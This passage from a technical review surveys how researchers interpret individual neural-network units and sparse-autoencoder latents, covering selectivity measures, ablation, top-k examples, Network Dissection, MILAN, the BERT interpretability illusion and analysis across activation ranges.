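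Their main conclusion still holds, because someone looking for the monarchs in a large collection couldn't rely on the unit alone. But the result reflects the difficulty of finding a rare class as much as it reflects the unit itself.

### Evidence without a detector

A unit can be useful evidence for a concept without being a good detector of it. In the example above, a monarch image is 11 times as likely as another image to produce an activation above the threshold, so such an activation raises the probability of a monarch from about 1 in 580 to 1 in 53. If three units gave independent evidence of this strength, the probability would be 71 percent when all three were active. Real units are rarely independent, but the next layer can combine thousands of them, so the network can recognize monarchs well even if no single unit is a good monarch detector.

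Gale and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that the unit probably responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, and that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. They consider it reasonable to require that, at some threshold, a unit detect more members of a class than it misses and make more correct detections than false alarms. A researcher who only wants to know what they can infer from a strong activation can use a lower standard.

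Recent work on larger models supports using selective units as evidence. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied neurons that recur in separately trained models. They matched two neurons if each correlated most strongly with the other over the same inputs. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in the number of neurons gave roughly three to five times as many matches. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues then used matched neurons to pick out text from one domain of computer code. Further training on that text worked as well as training on text with the correct domain labels.

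The strongest activations aren't always much better evidence than moderate ones. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that transformers concentrate reliable signals for a concept in the highest activations. With SAE latents, however, concept detection worked about equally well whether it used a small or large share of the strongest activations. One possible reason is that SAE training suppresses weak responses, which reduces the contrast between strong and moderate ones.

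SAE latents also miss examples of the concepts they seem to represent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human judges checked 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents and rated 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 percent for texts that did activate the latent.

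Such failures affected only 6 percent of these latents, but the study had already excluded many others, including rare latents and those that stayed inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in SAEs with more latents. The test is lenient because it counts any activation above zero. The butterfly unit might do well on a similar test, since its activation is exactly zero for few monarch images, but it is active on many other images too.

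### Removing selective units

None of these measures can show whether the network uses a unit. To find out, researchers can set the unit's activation to zero for every input (ablation) and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity index with the damage from removing the unit in three image networks, and found that the index was a poor guide to importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in the later ones. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units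 may be misleading, although they had tested selectivity only for classes, not for simpler features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that overall accuracy can hide the effect of a selective unit. They took a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Those two losses together reduce the overall figure by only about 0.1 points because it averages over all 365 kinds of places.

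When Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time from the bed unit's layer, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Removing units with a higher selectivity index tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class. The largest of 365 changes in class accuracy will usually look big partly by chance, so they also removed random combinations of units. This lowered accuracy on individual classes less than removing single units did.

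They then tested how well different measures predicted which class a unit's removal would hurt most. The selectivity index was right for 38.1 percent of units, and Network Dissection scores were right for 38.7 percent. The correlation between a unit's activation and the network's predicted probability for each class was right for 38.3 percent. The choice of measure made almost no difference here, even though the selectivity scores that Gale and colleagues compared often differed for the same unit.

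These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues reproduced for overall accuracy, because a selective unit can strongly affect accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. But a large effect on a class doesn't mean that the unit detects that class. The bed unit affects several room classes because those rooms contain beds, and "bed" isn't one of the 365 classes.

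### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation has two limitations, according to Leavitt and Morcos. If several units carry the same information, removing one may do no damage even though the information is essential. Ablation also disrupts a network that learned to work with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit.

They therefore used the selectivity index to train networks to be more or less selective. For ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. At 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the original network, and below 0.10 it got worse. ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its average index fell almost to zero. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they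 tested, and the strongest setting lowered ResNet18's accuracy to about 25 percent.

A network might have satisfied the new objective by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these also became less selective as training lowered the index.

The experiment shows that image networks can work well with very little class selectivity in single units, but an ordinary trained network may still use the selective units it has. Zhou and colleagues' ablation results suggest that it does, at least for some classes. Those results are more relevant to an auditor, who usually has to examine an existing network rather than one that could have solved the same task differently.

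A fairer test would compare single units with combinations that respond to the same feature. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) proposed removing units selective for a feature, such as curves, and measuring the damage on images that contain it. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing single curve-selective units. Zhou and colleagues' random combinations don't provide this test because they weren't chosen to respond to a particular feature.

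All these experiments used image classifiers that are now old and small, but later work on image networks has found both patterns again. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective channels from a fully trained ResNet-50 hurts overall accuracy less than removing random ones. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), Ji, Hu and colleagues removed a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes and found that accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives. They saw a similar pattern in ViT-B/16, an image transformer. These results are examples of individual neurons, not a survey.

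### Language models and sparse autoencoders

In recent studies of language models, researchers have similarly asked whether the SAE latents most closely associated with a behavior also affect it. Activation statistics can't show this, however many inputs one collects. Suppose two units always have the same activation, but the output depends only on the second. Every statistic in the previous section gives both units the same score, even though removing the first has no effect on the output.

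Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared activation statistics with a measure that uses the network's gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Their measure estimates the effect of a planned change, such as setting a latent to zero:

attribution = mean over prompts of (change in activation × gradient of the output)

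When the change affects several activations, the products are added together for each prompt before averaging.

Researchers tested SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. For each task, they selected up to ten latents with each method and removed them on new prompts. Removing latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients, for every combination of model and task. In most cases, it also had a larger effect than removing those chosen by the class mean difference.

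In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often a latent's rank fails to match its effect.

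The results differ partly because the regressions used only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect for a latent active only on earlier tokens. Attribution also has an advantage in this comparison because it is designed to predict the effect of an intervention. But it is an approximation that works best for small changes, and it became unreliable for most latents when Guo and colleagues pushed activations to five times their observed maximum. A large effect also doesn't establish what a latent means, since removing an unspecific latent can change the answer too.

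Studies of steering, which means changing a model's output by adding to a latent's activation, have found a similar gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that a latent can have little effect on the output even when its strongest inputs clearly match a concept. Latents with a strong effect on the output but a poor match to their inputs worked better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole SAEs and found almost no relationship between their interpretability and how much selecting latents improved steering, with a rank correlation of about −0.07.

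The relationship between how often a latent is active and its causal importance depends on the type of SAE, so activation frequency cannot replace a causal test. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) examined 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, rarely active latents were more likely to have a causal effect, with rank correlations between −0.70 and −0.10. In TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, the correlation was positive, at 0.74. The paper attributes this partly to a link in TopK SAEs between how often a latent is active and how strong its activations are, which affects the gradient-based measure of causal importance.

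Some researchers now require a latent to pass several kinds of test. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which studies a model for particle physics data, first checks whether a latent is associated with a concept, then whether it tracks that concept or something correlated with it. Only latents that pass both tests are then tested causally, by comparing the effect of changing them with that of changing other latents that are active about as often. This helps separate the effect of a concept from the disruption that changing any equally active latent might cause.

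## Reading a unit's strongest examples

Once a ranking or an ablation has shown that a unit deserves attention, a researcher still has to find out what it responds to. Researchers usually look at the *k* inputs that activate the unit most strongly, called its top-k examples or exemplars, and name whatever they have in common.

### From a dataset to a name

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a dataset. A concept that never occurs in it can't appear among the examples.
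2. Run the model on every input and record the unit's activation, pooling over positions if necessary.
3. Sort the inputs by activation.
4. Remove near-duplicates, such as several crops of one photograph or copies of one software license.
5. Show the first *k* inputs that remain, highlighting the part of each that activates the unit.
6. Name the pattern.

Ten copies of a document count as only one piece of evidence about a unit. But removing the copies can hide the fact that a unit responds only to one particular license text. It helps to show one copy and note how many others there were.

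The number of examples shown, *k*, affects how many of a unit's meanings a reader sees. Suppose a unit responds to two concepts, and the second accounts for one in ten of its strongest inputs. If the two are randomly mixed, a list of 5 examples omits the second concept 59 percent of the time, a list of 15 omits it 21 percent, and a list of 60 almost never does.

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used long lists of this kind to compare a network trained to recognize objects with one trained to recognize 205 kinds of places. To find the part of an image that mattered to a unit, they covered a small patch at each of about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer of the places network, the region that mattered averaged 72 pixels across, although a region 195 pixels across could in principle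 affect the unit.

They then showed crowd workers the relevant parts of each unit's 60 strongest images. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that didn't fit. As a check, they also had to reject three images with strongly negative activations before they could submit an answer. In each layer, around 60 percent of units had a precision above 75 percent, the cutoff that Gale and colleagues later adopted for their own comparison.

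The same worker chose the name and judged which images fitted it, so a broad name could raise a unit's precision.

### Matching units to labeled regions

Network Dissection replaces the workers' judgment with labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several image collections with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each channel, the method works as follows:

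1. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the channel's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
2. Enlarge the channel's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. Compare this area with the labeled area for each concept, using intersection over union across the whole dataset.
4. Give the channel the name of the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

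A score of 0.04 is a low threshold, because an active area and a labeled area of the same size can reach it by sharing only about 8 percent of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown score at most 0.30, and that only a small fraction of units in the most interpretable network exceed 0.04.

The fixed threshold partly causes the low scores. If a concept covers 5 percent of all pixels and a channel can be active on only 0.5 percent, the score can't exceed about 0.10, even if every active pixel shows the concept. For a concept that covers more than about 12.5 percent of the pixels, the score can't reach 0.04. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a unit doesn't detect something large, such as sky.

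Bau and colleagues also checked the names with human raters, who saw 15 images per unit with the most active regions highlighted. They checked only units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the names from Network Dissection and 91 percent of the names people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, because the dataset had too few labels for simple colors and textures.

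The later *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) calculates the scores on held-out images and shows each unit's name next to its five strongest images. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on places, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. One unit, an airplane detector, scored 0.09.

A fixed list of labels can't name a pattern that nobody put on the list. MILAN, the method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes free descriptions instead. It represents each unit by its 15 strongest images, with a mask over each image that shows where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven image networks, and these descriptions served as training data for a model that describes new units. MILAN chooses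 the description with the highest value of

score = log *p*(description | examples) − 0.2 × log *p*(description)

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these examples that way. The second favors descriptions that people rarely use for other units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these examples and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. The first term alone would favor "animals", but with both terms "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.38, so MILAN would choose the more specific description.

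On an AlexNet not used to train MILAN, MILAN's descriptions matched human ones more closely than Network Dissection's labels did (text similarity of 0.38 versus 0.24). But the human annotators described the same 15 images that MILAN was given, so this tests how well MILAN describes those images, not how well they represent the unit. MILAN's descriptions can also omit part of what the images show, as when it left out the cupcakes for a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

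### The case for real examples

Top-k examples are easy to collect because one pass through a dataset produces a list for every unit in the network, and no labels are necessary. They are also real inputs of the kind the network has to process in use.

The main alternative is activation maximization, which Gale and colleagues used to generate their images. Feucht and Bau trace it to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who started with a random image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise a unit's activation. In theory, a generated image shows only the features that activate the unit, while a photograph also contains whatever usually appears with them. For example, if the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs' faces, it is hard to tell whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes.

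Experiments with people have not confirmed this advantage. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a channel of InceptionV1. The participants then guessed which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. In the first experiment, with 10 participants, they were right 92 percent of the time after seeing real examples and 82 percent after seeing generated images, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with real examples. Without any examples, they did little better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

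A second experiment varied which images its 23 participants saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73 percent for real images and 64 percent for generated ones. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91 percent for real images and 72 percent for generated ones. Experts did no better than other participants. Adding weakly activating images is therefore an easy way to improve the usual list, although most published lists leave them out.

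Real examples may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural inputs. They also note that their test was as easy as possible, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations.

Real examples help much less when people have to identify what in an image causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and analyzed the responses of those who passed the quality checks.

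Accuracy was 67 percent with either generated images or real examples, and 60 percent with no examples. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 percent. Neither kind of example was much better than guessing from the photograph alone. A name based on top-k examples may therefore describe the kind of image in which a unit is active but be wrong about the feature that activates it.

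In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected over 130,000 responses for 767 units from nine image networks. Real examples also helped people more than generated images in every one of these networks. With real examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time, and their accuracy was no higher for newer or larger networks than for InceptionV1, from 2014. Accuracy fell sharply when the test images produced slightly less extreme activations.

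They also found that the units people understood well from real examples were often not the ones people understood well from generated images. The two scores were moderately correlated in a few networks and had no clear relationship in the others. The sparseness of a unit's activations also had no meaningful relationship with how well people understood it, so ranking units by sparseness would not have found the ones with the clearest examples.

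Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replacing the participants with a model that estimates how similar two images look. A unit scores well if the test images that strongly activate it look more like its strongly activating examples than its weakly activating ones. Across units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. Automation let them score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate networks tended to score lower.

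The close match suggests that people solve the task largely by visual similarity. A high score shows that a unit's strongest images look alike, but they can look alike for reasons that have little to do with the unit.

Generated images can also mislead because a network's owner can manipulate them. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the generated images showed arbitrary patterns, with almost no change in accuracy on real photographs. They also found that an unaltered InceptionV1 processes generated images very differently from photographs in most of its layers, so the images can mislead even without tampering.

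Some units have a generated image but no real examples that activate them. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 channels in a ResNet-50 that gave zero on every ImageNet training image, yet the images generated for such channels looked no different from those for other channels. Readers can see the problem in a sorted list of real inputs if the list includes the activations, which are all zero.

### One neuron, several meanings

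The best-known failure of top-k examples comes from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, set out to learn what individual neurons in its last layer stood for. They used four corpora:

| Corpus | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
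| A random sample of English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Novels published online | 198,085 |

BERT turns each of these 624,712 sentences into a list of 768 numbers, and the study treats each number as the activation of one neuron. The researchers looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations in each corpus.

Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret in each of the three corpora with published examples. Among the Quora questions, its strongest examples were questions about the meaning of songs, with the titles in quotation marks. Among the question-answering passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were sentences in which a character took something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have found a convincing interpretation, with no sign that another corpus would contradict it.

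To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons with random weights. The rest contained sentences drawn at random. The researchers mixed the three kinds together, and the annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from but not whether a set was strongly activating or random.

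| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten strongest sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 of ten random sentences. Across the four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

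### Why the patterns changed

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each corpus covers only a narrow part of the language. A simple classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from BERT's 768 activation values, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space of possible activations. The sentences that activate a unit most strongly then come from a different region in each corpus, and there is no reason for them to share a topic.

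Another cause is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the strongest sentences in any direction may share a topic simply because they are neighbors. Similarly, if everyone in a country lives in villages, the ten northernmost houses will probably be in the same village, even though "north" has nothing to do with that village in particular. The northernmost houses in another country will be in a different village, just as the strongest sentences in another dataset may share a different topic.

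To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's strongest sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. They measured how much the two distributions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they hadn't. The difference supports the explanation, but both values are so low that the test is weak evidence for the paper's stronger claim that most of the patterns arise this way.

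The remaining cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. At least one annotator found a pattern in 52 percent of the sets of random sentences. The annotators also differed greatly, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

A few unusual sentences do not seem to explain the whole illusion. It persisted after the researchers removed the 1 percent of Quora questions most distant from the others, and even after they removed the most distant 10 percent. Unusual questions did appear often among the strongest examples. The most distant 1 percent filled 48 percent of the places in the neurons' top tens, and one question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

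Some of BERT's neurons do track the same words in every corpus. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each common word rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. By chance, 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs would show such a trend. In a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent did, and 1.9 percent did in all four corpora, where chance would produce almost none. Many of the tracked words are common ones such as "can" and "is", which a reader would hardly notice in a list of ten sentences.

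### The result for random directions

The strongest sentences for random directions formed clear patterns just as often as those for neurons. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, and there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use it, so finding a pattern in a neuron's strongest sentences is not evidence that the neuron is special. This is a more serious problem than neuron 221 having a different meaning in each corpus, which a researcher could address by adding more corpora and describing the neuron as polysemantic.

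A pattern was almost six times as likely in these lists as in random sentences. The lists therefore contain information about how BERT arranges sentences, but not about the neuron. The samples are too small to show that neurons and random directions are exactly equal, since the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points either way.

In AlexNet, single channels did differ from random mixtures of channels. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures that together carried the same information, and Network Dissection could match 80 percent fewer distinct concepts to the mixtures.

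The results likely differ in part because the units are of different types. AlexNet applies ReLU to each channel separately, which gives single channels a special role. The 768 numbers in BERT's last layer don't pass through such a function one at a time, so there is less reason to expect a concept to line up with any one of them. The tests also differ, since Network Dissection looks for overlap with a fixed list of concepts, while Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted any pattern a person could find, including sentences of the same length. People might well have found patterns among the strongest images for AlexNet's random mixtures too.

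### Later models and sparse autoencoders

The BERT study covers one small model, and the researchers examined its earlier layers only informally. Later work suggests that the illusion is less of a problem for some kinds of neurons. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that raise the probability of one particular next word in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. They selected these neurons by their outgoing weights, so a neuron's link to its word didn't depend on the choice of examples.

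Neo and colleagues also drew their 10,000 texts from the Pile, a collection that includes books, code and academic papers. Each set of 20 strongest texts came from at least two parts of the collection, and most came from four or more. They argue that a pattern is more convincing when it appears in different kinds of text. But they didn't repeat the comparison with random directions, and they concede that a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text could still mislead.

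A mixed collection helps less if one part of it produces stronger activations than the others. In the BERT study, the ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations in two corpora overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons. In the other 62 percent, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any from the other, so a top ten drawn from the merged corpora would have come from just one of them and would not have shown the second meaning.

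Researchers who study learned directions, such as SAE latents, also need to compare them with directions from untrained networks. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped images that produced similar activations in a ResNet-50 and used each group to define a direction. The five strongest images for these directions looked more alike than the five strongest for single neurons, but the same gap existed in networks with random weights. Klindt and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues also found directions in untrained language models that were easier to interpret than single neurons.

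Similar inputs produce similar activations even in an untrained network, so a method that looks for groups of activations will find groups of similar inputs. Clear top-k examples for an SAE latent may therefore reflect structure in the data that the model never learned to use.

### Checks before naming a unit

The most direct way to check an interpretation is with a second dataset that differs from the first in source and style. Researchers should rank the examples in each dataset separately, so that one dataset doesn't fill the whole list, and describe the pattern in each before comparing them. They should also compare the activation values, because every dataset has a top ten even if the unit barely responds to anything in it. If the strongest activation is 12 in one dataset and 0.8 in another, the second list shows only weak responses and is poor evidence against the first interpretation.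 If both lists reach about 12 and have different patterns, the first interpretation is wrong or incomplete.

A random-direction baseline shows how often a layer produces clear patterns even for directions chosen at random. Researchers should prepare the list of strongest examples for each random direction exactly as they do for a real unit. For an SAE, the random directions should come from the layer that the SAE reconstructs, because a random mixture of thousands of latents is a less relevant comparison. Training a second SAE on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the clarity comes from the data and the method alone.

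The baseline needs enough lists to be informative. If people find patterns for 80 percent of units and 60 percent of random directions, a study needs about 80 lists of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The BERT study had 25 lists of one kind and 33 of the other.

Blind annotation keeps expectations from influencing the result. Someone other than the annotators should mix the lists for real units with lists for random directions and lists of random inputs, all in the same format and without the activations. At least two annotators should then independently read every list, write down any pattern and mark the examples that show it. Annotators should be able to answer that there is no pattern, and the researchers should report how often annotators find a pattern in the random inputs.

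## Reading the rest of the activation range

A list of strongest examples covers only the top of a unit's activation range. The unit may respond to something else at lower activations, which a researcher would miss however carefully they checked the list.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 on 50 inputs that show concept X, 4 on 2,000 inputs that show an unrelated concept Y, and 0 on everything else. Its 20 strongest examples all show X. But 2,000 of the 2,050 inputs that activate it show Y, so a name based on X would be wrong most of the time the unit was active.

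The tail-weighted share of X, which weights each activation by raising it to a power, lies between these two views. For this unit, each power gives X the same share as a top-k list of a particular length:

| Power | Share of X | Top-k list with the same share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2,050 inputs |
| 1 | 5.3% | 939 inputs |
| 2 | 11% | 445 inputs |
| 4 | 39% | 128 inputs |
| 8 | 94% | 53 inputs |

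A power of 0 counts active inputs. Higher powers give more weight to X, which overtakes Y at a power of about 4.5. By a power of 8, the result is nearly the same as for the top 20, where X's share is 100 percent.

How quickly this happens depends on the gap between the two activation levels. If the unit's activation on Y were 8 instead of 4, the top 20 would still all show X, but X's share at the eighth power would be only 6 percent. A tail-weighted measure can therefore reveal a second concept that activates the unit almost as strongly as the first, which a short top-k list would miss.

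A random sample of active inputs has the opposite weakness, since 20 of them would include no X about 61 percent of the time. It is better to divide the range from 0 to 9 into equal intervals and draw a few inputs from each, which shows both concepts. Bricken and colleagues used 11 such intervals when they judged units by hand, because many neurons that look monosemantic from their strongest examples are polysemantic at lower activations. Deciles, which each contain a tenth of the active inputs, would separate the concepts less well, because nine of them would contain only Y and the top one would still be three quarters Y.

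### Causal effect across the range

These shares describe a unit's activations, but not how much those activations affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured that effect for channels in the image network ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on each image in ImageNet's validation set. They defined a channel's impact on an image as the average of the two changes, after dividing each by the network's total and reversing the sign of the change in loss.

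They then sorted the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated

top impact = (sum of |impact| over the highest-activating images) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, the top 10 percent of images would have 10 percent of the impact. The averages were:

| Highest-activating images | All channels | First layer | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
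| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.32% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

On average, the 15 images that MILAN uses to describe a unit therefore account for about 0.25% of a channel's effect.

An image among the 15 strongest still has almost nine times the impact of an average image, but there are only 15 of them among 50,000. Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread quite evenly across inputs. This fits the first layer, but in the last block the top tenth has almost four times the impact it would have under an even spread.

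Their measure probably overstates how useful channels are at low activations. Removing a channel can change the loss slightly even if the channel does nothing useful on that image. Because the measure ignores the sign of each change, these small effects add up over thousands of images instead of canceling. The figures also don't apply to SAE latents, which are usually at exactly zero. Setting a latent to zero changes nothing where it is already zero, so the whole effect comes from the few inputs that activate it.

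Oikarinen and Weng divided each channel's activation range into eight equal intervals and calculated which classes the images in each interval belonged to. Channel 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods based on the images that activate a channel most missed the response to dog-like animals. Channel 140 responds to different kinds of birds at different activations, so a change along the range doesn't always mean that a channel responds to unrelated concepts.

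### Descriptions that cover the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation:

predicted activation = *w*₁ × P(concept 1) + *w*₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Each P is the probability that the image shows the concept, taken either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well text matches an image. A regression that favors few nonzero weights first produces a shortlist of concepts. The method then adds concepts one at a time, trying ten candidates at each step, and stops when it has ten concepts or when another would improve the prediction too little.

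For the unit that responds to X and Y, the ideal linear explanation is 9 × P(X) + 4 × P(Y). A regression limited to one concept would select Y, even though all the strongest examples show X, because it minimizes squared error. Leaving out Y would add 2,000 × 4² = 32,000 to the total squared error, while leaving out X would add only 50 × 9² = 4,050. The same sums give X its 11 percent share at a power of 2.

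Linear explanations predict activations better than descriptions of the strongest images do, but still not well. For ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations on new images was 0.38 when the probabilities came from SigLIP, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method and 0.09 for MILAN. Oikarinen and Weng then ran the network with predicted activations in place of the real ones. This disturbed the loss only 7 percent less than using the channel's mean activation for every image. They think much of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

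Another approach is to write a separate description for each part of the range. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended Network Dissection beyond the highest activations. Their method has two steps:

1. Use a clustering algorithm to split the channel's nonzero activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest.
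2. For each range, find the combination of up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, whose labeled area best matches the area where the activation is in that range.

In the last layer of the image network ResNet18, the match, measured by intersection over union, averaged 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest. This difference may not mean that the method explains weak activations best, because the labels for the lowest range were often lists of colors, such as "black OR blue OR gray", and the same few labels recurred across many channels. Common colors cover much of almost every image, so they overlap well with any activation range that does the same. Untrained networks also produced labels of this kind, in all five ranges.

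La Rosa and colleagues call a range unspecialized if it has one of these default labels. They counted such ranges for 128 randomly chosen channels in each of two networks, one measured after ReLU and the other in a layer without it:

| Range | ResNet18, with ReLU | DenseNet161, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 5% |
| Second | 37% | 60% |
| Middle | 1% | 95% |
| Fourth | 0% | 30% |
| Highest | 0% | 5% |

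In both networks, the activation ranges near zero lack a specific meaning. After ReLU, zero is the bottom of the range. Without ReLU, activations can be negative, so zero is near the middle and strongly negative activations can be as specific as strongly positive ones.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) updates the method by replacing human labels with those of a model that can mark any concept the user names. The overlap scores are misleading in the same way, averaging 0.21 in the lowest activation range and 0.08 in the highest. Researchers therefore need to compare each range with the same range in an untrained network before treating high overlap as evidence of meaning.

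The 2023 study also found that labels in ReLU layers tended to become more specific as activations rose. A channel might respond weakly to buildings or sky and strongly to a particular kind of object. The weak activations often surrounded the object that produced the strong ones, so what looks like a second meaning is sometimes just the object's background. This doesn't explain cases like channel 368, which responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.

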